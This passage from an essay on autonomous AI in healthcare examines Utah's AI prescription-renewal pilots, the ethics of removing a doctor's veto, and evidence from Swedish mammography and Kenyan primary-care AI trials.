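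Autonomous diagnosis is older than these programmes. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting them. It does only this, and patients who test positive are referred to an eye specialist, who decides on treatment. ARPA-H, a federal research agency, now has a more ambitious programme called Advocate, which aims to build AI agents to manage cardiovascular disease, Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare. Managing heart disease can mean changing doses as a patient gets worse, which Doctronic's system is not allowed to do.

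### Conditions for removing prior approval

The office's general rule is to be less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would cause greater harm that is harder to undo. Its contracts also rely on a narrow task, measured error, referral to a human and the patient's agreement. These conditions are sensible, but how much protection they give depends on the details.

Reversibility depends on how quickly a mistake does harm compared with how quickly someone reviews it. A patient whose skin reacts to an acne cream can stop using it, so a review a week later is usually soon enough. That review may come too late for a patient who has started to bleed on apixaban. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic ask patients on anticoagulants about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each renewal, and refer the case to a physician if any answer is yes. It also wanted regular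 physician visits and up-to-date laboratory results.

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do permanent damage, because a patient who runs out of apixaban may develop a clot. For such drugs, the system could limit the risks of both renewing and delaying by authorising a few days' supply when it finds no warning signs, while a physician reviews the longer renewal.

A narrow task is easier to test, but only if the limits are right. The office said Doctronic's list excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but in the same memorandum it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. Clinicians independent of the company should therefore check each drug rather than rely on a general description.

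Measuring a system's error rate reliably requires enough of the cases that matter. Suppose 10 of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the software catches all 10. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Before treating real patients, the company could test the software on hundreds of simulated patients who have reasons to be refused, and outside evaluators could choose those test cases.

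Sampling in the final phase measures error but protects few individual patients. Suppose a system makes 2,000 renewals a month and 10 are wrong. On average, a 10% sample will include one of them a month, and a 5% sample will include one every two months. Prior approval should end only if the remaining errors are rare and mild enough for patients to bear without a doctor catching them.

Referral works only if a clinician responds in time. Legion's chatbot must refer patients immediately if it detects signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. But urgent cases may take up to 24 business hours to reach a clinician's queue, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, which is too long for someone in danger. A system also cannot refer a problem it has not detected, so patients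 and pharmacists need their own way to reach a physician.

### What the patient still decides

Under Doctronic's contract, patients learn before the renewal begins that they are dealing with AI, and they must consent to take part. They can ask for a physician at any point, and the office adds that they don't have to give a reason. They can also decline to take the drug, so they keep the right to refuse even when no doctor decides.

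The clinician's share of the decision changes more. In an autonomous programme, physicians and officials decide which treatments are reasonable when they write the protocol and approve the drug list, and the software then applies their rules to each patient. Patients can't persuade the software to make an exception, so they need access to a physician who can make one. That access should be free and quick, because a patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment has little choice about using the AI.

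A patient's consent can't replace medical judgment. Someone who agrees to let software renew a prescription has not agreed to a dangerous drug interaction they could not have recognised.

A renewal also continues an earlier choice, which the patient may no longer want. The eight checks in Doctronic's protocol cover matters such as side effects, interactions and whether the drug works, but not whether the patient still wants the treatment. A woman of 85 might have started a cholesterol tablet at 65 and now prefer to take as few medicines as possible. The system could find that the tablet works and causes no problems, and renew it for another 90 days. Doctronic could ask whether she wants to discuss stopping or changing the drug, and refer her to a clinician if she says yes.

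## How do ethicists weigh authority against accuracy, efficiency and access?

Utah's officials would stop requiring a doctor's prior approval if software proved safe and helped more patients get their medicine. The state's medical board objects to any prescription renewal that no clinician has assessed. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about how much weight a doctor's authority should have relative to other goods. Results from the pilot cannot settle the second disagreement.

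### Three ways to weigh authority

Some ethicists treat authority as a constraint that other values may not override. A competent patient's right to refuse treatment usually has this status. A surgeon may not operate against such a patient's will, even if she could prove that the operation would add ten years to the patient's life.

Authority can also be a presumption, meaning that the doctor decides unless strong evidence shows that another arrangement serves patients better. Funer and Wiesing take this view of physicians' discretion, since they accept that it may rightly shrink. *When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?*, an ethics paper on AI that reads spinal scans, reports that many scholars oppose full automation because the technology is not good enough yet. It then considers what would follow if the technology improved enough.

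On a third view, authority is one value among several, with no presumption in its favour. Suppose one modest study suggests that no longer requiring a doctor's approval would prevent one death in every 10,000 decisions. Someone who treats the requirement as a constraint would keep it, someone who presumes in its favour would ask for better evidence before dropping it, and someone who weighs it as one value among several might drop it now.

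The best-known framework in medical ethics is closest to the third view. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Each is binding unless it conflicts with another that carries more weight in the case, and none has automatic priority. Beauchamp and Childress also limit when one principle may override another. For example, there must be no morally better alternative, and the infringement must go no further than necessary. These limits partly protect each principle, as a presumption would.

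In the four principles framework, autonomy mainly means the patient's autonomy, and a doctor's authority is not itself one of the principles. Anyone who uses the framework to defend a doctor's authority has to show that it prevents harm, does good, supports the patient's choices or makes care fairer.

Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, gives the doctor more weight. She favours using AI to assist clinicians over rejecting it or using it to replace them. She argues that AI has a limited capacity for compassion, communication, trust and respect for autonomy, and that replacing clinicians could leave nobody properly accountable for harm. Most of these reasons concern what AI cannot do well, so her strong presumption in favour of assistance could weaken if AI improves. Saadeh and colleagues come closer to treating human authority as a fixed requirement. They say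 that healthcare decisions belong to patients, that software should never have a decisive role, and that a human should be in the loop at every stage of care.

*Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, found respondents split over a proposed rule that health professionals will not give up their role in patient care to an AI. Some who rejected it wondered what AI was for if professionals still made every decision and carried all the responsibility. Supporters said that AI is imperfect. That is a good reason for a presumption but not for a constraint, because it would no longer justify the rule if AI became much more reliable than professionals.

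### The argument from accuracy

The case for removing a doctor's veto on grounds of accuracy goes as follows:

1. Clinical decisions should aim at the patient's good.
2. For some decisions, a system alone achieves more of that good than a doctor who can veto its output.
3. The doctor's veto is valuable only as a means to the patient's good.
4. For those decisions, hospitals should therefore remove the veto.

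Emanuel and his co-authors come close to making this argument in their *JAMA* essay. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar argument, that a human reviewer adds noise when the system is consistently more accurate. The conclusion applies only to certain decisions and leaves the patient's right to refuse in place.

Most people would agree that clinical decisions should aim at the patient's good, but they disagree about what that includes. Hirmiz draws on Eric Cassell's account of healing as the wellbeing of the whole patient, and on Mathison and Davis's view that medicine should promote patients' values. On these accounts, if a patient does not want extra months of life, a system that adds them has done no better than a doctor who would not have added them.

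Researchers would need to compare an AI system acting alone with doctors who can veto it, in real patients and on outcomes that matter to those patients, to show that the system does better alone. A veto can lower accuracy, because doctors may overrule more correct recommendations than wrong ones, but most direct comparisons use written cases. Two large bodies of research from real clinics, on breast screening in Sweden and primary care in Kenya, test related claims.

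### What did the Swedish mammography trial show?

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas.

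Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening round or within two years of her last one.

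| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant rise in false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That narrowly met the researchers' preset requirement that AI-supported reading be less than 20% worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

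Whether AI-supported reading was better depends on which outcome counts. It found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to unnecessary treatment. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra detection reflects a real benefit, because most of these cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Better survival would be stronger evidence, but measuring it requires longer follow-up.

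The trial also provides little evidence about removing doctors altogether, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial did show that a hospital can remove a second human opinion from many decisions and still detect more cancers.

Another trial, AITIC, went further by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms without a doctor reading them. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists' workload fell by 64% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 15%, which was above the limit the researchers had set. With ordinary digital mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3%. If that means percentage points, about eight more women were recalled for each extra cancer found. Which strategy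 is better for a woman depends on more than accuracy, because one who fears missing a cancer may think the extra recalls worthwhile, while one who has already been through a needless biopsy may not.

### What did AI advice change in Kenyan clinics?

Kenya has few doctors, and clinical officers, who complete three years of training and then a supervised internship, provide much of its primary care. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may keep the original decision. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect in a baby. A specialist confirmed the defect, and Njeri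 said that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool in about 39,600 visits at 15 clinics. (The paper's headline figure is 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579.) Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the records without knowing which group they came from. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

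OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote it. The raters saw only the written record, and AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect more complete notes rather than better care.

A later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured outcomes for 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval (45% lower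 to 8% higher) includes no effect. Experts rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better in the AI group.

The trial complicates the case for clinicians' discretion. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 195 of those were cases of full compliance, so the panel objected to at least 521 of the 805 responses that departed from the advice, or 65%.

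Those figures suggest that officers often rejected good advice. But the trial had no group in which the advice took effect automatically, so it cannot show whether patients would do better that way. Reviewers may also have missed good reasons that officers did not write down, such as a patient being unable to pay for a test. Serious outcomes were also rare, which made any improvement hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays could take more than 100,000 patients.

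Penda's officers kept the final decision in both studies, but in the first they faced pressure from managers, who tracked how often each officer left a red alert unresolved and told officers how they ranked against colleagues. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an unresolved alert could reflect a deliberate disagreement. An officer who rightly rejected bad advice would have ranked lower for it. Agweyu and colleagues say that their trial added no incentives to follow the advice.

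### Does it matter in itself that someone can answer?

The argument from accuracy also assumes that a doctor's veto is only a means to better care. Saadeh and colleagues object that nobody can properly assign responsibility for the result when software takes over a decision but its seller still calls the software "support". In the focus groups described in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, clinicians and others wanted AI to remain a support tool, with clinicians accountable for the outcome, although some doubted that human decisions are more reliable than AI.

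A patient can have an interest in having someone explain a mistake, admit it and apologise, even when this changes nothing about her health. If this matters in itself, an arrangement that provides it could be better even if it is slightly less accurate.

Suppose an AI system makes 8 serious errors in 1,000 decisions, and a doctor who can veto its decisions makes 10. Some patients might accept the two extra errors to have a doctor who knows their case and is accountable for it. Few would accept them if the doctor made 80. Accountability therefore seems to matter apart from accuracy, but not enough to justify keeping the doctor's veto however many errors it adds.

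The hospital could also provide it without a veto, by naming a senior clinician who approved the system for a particular task, reviews its mistakes and meets patients it has harmed. That clinician would know less about each patient than a treating doctor does, but might explain an error better than a doctor who had a minute to approve the output. This may be enough for a narrow task such as clearing low-risk scans.

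### When the alternative is no care

The argument from access starts with patients who have no doctor for AI to replace. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician at UCLA, made it in an April 2026 article in the Los Angeles Times. He describes patients who cannot get refills and a urinary infection that spread to the kidneys because treatment came too late. He writes that most Americans are choosing "between AI and nothing" rather than between AI and a trusted family doctor. Zikry acknowledges in the article that he had recently joined Counsel Health, a company that uses AI to provide medical care.

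His commercial interest does not refute the argument, but his main factual claim needs more support. He notes that one in three Americans now consult chatbots about their health. Some of them have a doctor, so the figure does not show how many would otherwise go without care.

The argument is powerful where patients really have no alternative. Suppose 1,000 people need a prescription renewed, but only 700 can reach a doctor. Serious harm follows in 0.5% of cases when a doctor handles the renewal, 1% when software does, and 5% when the patient goes without.

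| Arrangement | Expected cases of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Doctors only, so 300 people go without | 3.5 + 15 = 18.5 |
| Software for everyone | 10 |
| Doctors for 700, software for the other 300 | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 |

In this example, software is twice as dangerous as a doctor, yet allowing it prevents most of the harm. Someone who treats a doctor's approval as a strict requirement would have to leave 300 people without medicine to preserve a safeguard they cannot use. But the best arrangement keeps doctors for everyone who can reach one, so the example supports using software where care is missing, not to replace doctors elsewhere.

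One objection is that this creates two-tier medicine, in which richer patients see doctors and poorer ones get software. In the example, the 300 people face twice the risk of the other 700. But banning the software would raise that to ten times the risk and help nobody, so inequality alone is a poor reason for a ban.

The reply is more convincing as a prediction. Once officials accept software as adequate for poorer patients, they may stop paying for clinics. If 400 of the 700 people lost their doctor and used software instead, expected harm would rise from 6.5 cases to 8.5, still well below 18.5, but those 400 people would be worse off. A state that allows software to fill gaps could require health services to maintain their existing clinics, and check whether they do.

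Another reply is that governments should fix the shortage of doctors instead. They should certainly try, but training doctors takes years, and a patient who has run out of tablets needs them this week. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and no training programme will close that gap soon. But a government can also expand other kinds of staffing, such as Kenya's clinical officers, while it tests software.

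Some shortages of care come from rules rather than a lack of doctors. Zikry points out that people in many countries can buy treatments for cold sores and yeast infections without a prescription. Where a drug is safe enough to sell this way, lawmakers could let patients buy it. Patients would then have more authority than if they needed approval from a doctor or a program.

Access to poor care may not help much. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Zikry himself wants independent evidence of safety before companies deploy a system, tests of whether people can manipulate it, and a clear route to compensation. A clinical officer saw every patient in the Penda studies, so the studies do not show how patients would fare with software alone.

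### Who gets the time that AI saves?

Sparrow and Hatherley doubt that AI will give doctors more time with patients, as its supporters often say it will. The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes it will free clinicians from electronic records, but doctors would still have to check what the software wrote. Developers who fear lawsuits may also make it flag anything that could be relevant, which would give doctors more to read. Hospitals may use any time saved to treat more people, because demand for healthcare is almost unlimited and managers can count patients more easily than they can measure good conversations.

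This prediction was based on incentives, and the evidence since then is mixed. *Medicine Beyond Machines*, a viewpoint article, reports that software for drafting consultation notes has saved time for some groups, such as family doctors, but has not made clinicians in general more efficient. In the Penda trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI.

The Swedish trial saved 48,444 readings, or about 807 hours at an assumed one minute each. A hospital could use that time to talk to women who need more tests or to shorten the waiting list for scans, or it could employ fewer radiologists. Gommers hopes that radiologists will turn to other clinical work and that patients will wait less, but the number of readings saved doesn't show whether either happens.

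In California, hospitals and nurses gave opposing accounts of AI in patient care. In the hospital association's notice against AB 1979, Farouk wrote that AI tools reduce burnout and increase the time available for patient care. National Nurses United, in a press release, accused employers of wanting machines to overrule nurses. In the same release, Assemblymember Bonta warned against relying exclusively on AI to do things "quicker and cheaper".

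The nurses' leaders also fear for their members' jobs. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of the California Nurses Association, said that employers were bringing AI into work that belongs to nurses and doctors, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language news report. According to the same report, another union filed complaints in July against the health system Kaiser Permanente, alleging that an algorithm recommended levels of mental healthcare without supervision by a licensed clinician. A Kaiser spokesperson did not address the complaint but said that clinicians, not technology, make care decisions.

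Both sides have money at stake, and neither the hospital association's notice nor the nurses' press release gives figures on how hospitals have used the time. A hospital could provide them by publishing its appointment lengths, waiting times and patients per clinician before and after it adopts a system.

If a clinic has a six-month waiting list, seeing more people may do more good than giving current patients longer appointments. However, higher volume leaves doctors less time to check the system's advice. The harder case is when a hospital cuts staff and patients gain neither time nor access.

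### Why does a patient's refusal differ from a doctor's override?

Accuracy, access and efficiency can all be reasons against a doctor's veto, but they are much weaker reasons against a patient's refusal. If PE-TER became far more accurate than any doctor, Dr Parker's case for overriding it would weaken, but the patient could still refuse anticoagulants, because the drug would enter the patient's body and the patient would suffer any clot or bleed.

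This asymmetry explains why someone can consistently treat the patient's refusal as a constraint and the doctor's override as a presumption. It can also limit the doctor's authority to decline a treatment. Suppose the patient wants the full dose that PE-TER recommends and Dr Parker declines to prescribe it. Doctors may decline treatments they consider unsuitable, largely because they are better judges of what is medically reasonable. If PE-TER's recommendations had proved more reliable than her judgement for patients like this one, she would need a more specific reason to decline, such as a fact that the system had not taken into account.

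However, the two kinds of authority are not fully separate. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* considers the reply that patients keep control over an autonomous machine because they can still say no. But patients can say no only if they notice that there is something to refuse. For example, a man who wants to avoid hospital may not realise that the drug he has accepted requires frequent visits for tests, but a doctor who knows him may realise this and stop the order.

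*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* describes a "reliability gap", in which neither the clinician nor the patient can truly verify what an algorithm has done, and relies on the clinician's competence and commitment to close it. Part of a doctor's authority therefore exists to protect the patient's authority. Studies that count cancers or diagnostic errors do not measure how well doctors provide this protection, so it is easier to justify removing the doctor's veto over an AI system when reading a scan than when choosing a treatment.

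### Who rejects the asymmetry?

Some critics think a doctor's authority is more than a means to good results. One version of this view appeals to the internal morality of medicine, the idea that medicine has its own ethical standards, which come from its purpose of healing. Hirmiz holds that new technology does not cancel a doctor's duties to show compassion and to recognise the patient as a person. On such a view, a doctor who carries out a system's order that she believes is wrong is no longer practising medicine properly, even if the system turns out to be right.

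That is a good reason to let her decline to take part, much as doctors can already decline to perform an abortion, but a weaker reason to stop a hospital from offering the system's treatment to patients who want it. Nor does a doctor need a veto to be compassionate, since she can still sit with a frightened patient and explain a result she had no power to change.

Other critics of the asymmetry deny that a patient's refusal deserves special protection. The philosopher Sarah Conly argued in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that the state may sometimes prevent people from making choices that defeat their own long-term aims, because human reasoning is so prone to error. She was writing mainly about public policy, but her argument makes it fair to ask why patients' mistakes can't justify removing their veto if doctors' mistakes can justify removing theirs.

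One practical argument for a patient's right to refuse treatment is that a doctor or system has to know her aims to overrule her for their sake, and relatives and preference predictors are often wrong about them. People may also avoid hospitals if they expect to be treated by force. Both arguments defend the right by its consequences, so they support a very strong presumption against overruling patients, not an absolute constraint. They would be much weaker if a system could one day predict patients' settled aims almost perfectly.

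Those who defend a constraint have to say that forced treatment would wrong the patient even then. A woman who refuses an operation has decided what may happen to her body, not simply made a prediction about her own welfare that a better predictor could correct. A surgeon who operates anyway takes that decision from her, even if she is later glad to be alive. This defence protects her from being overruled for her own good, but not necessarily when her refusal would put other people in serious danger, as it might if she had an infectious disease.
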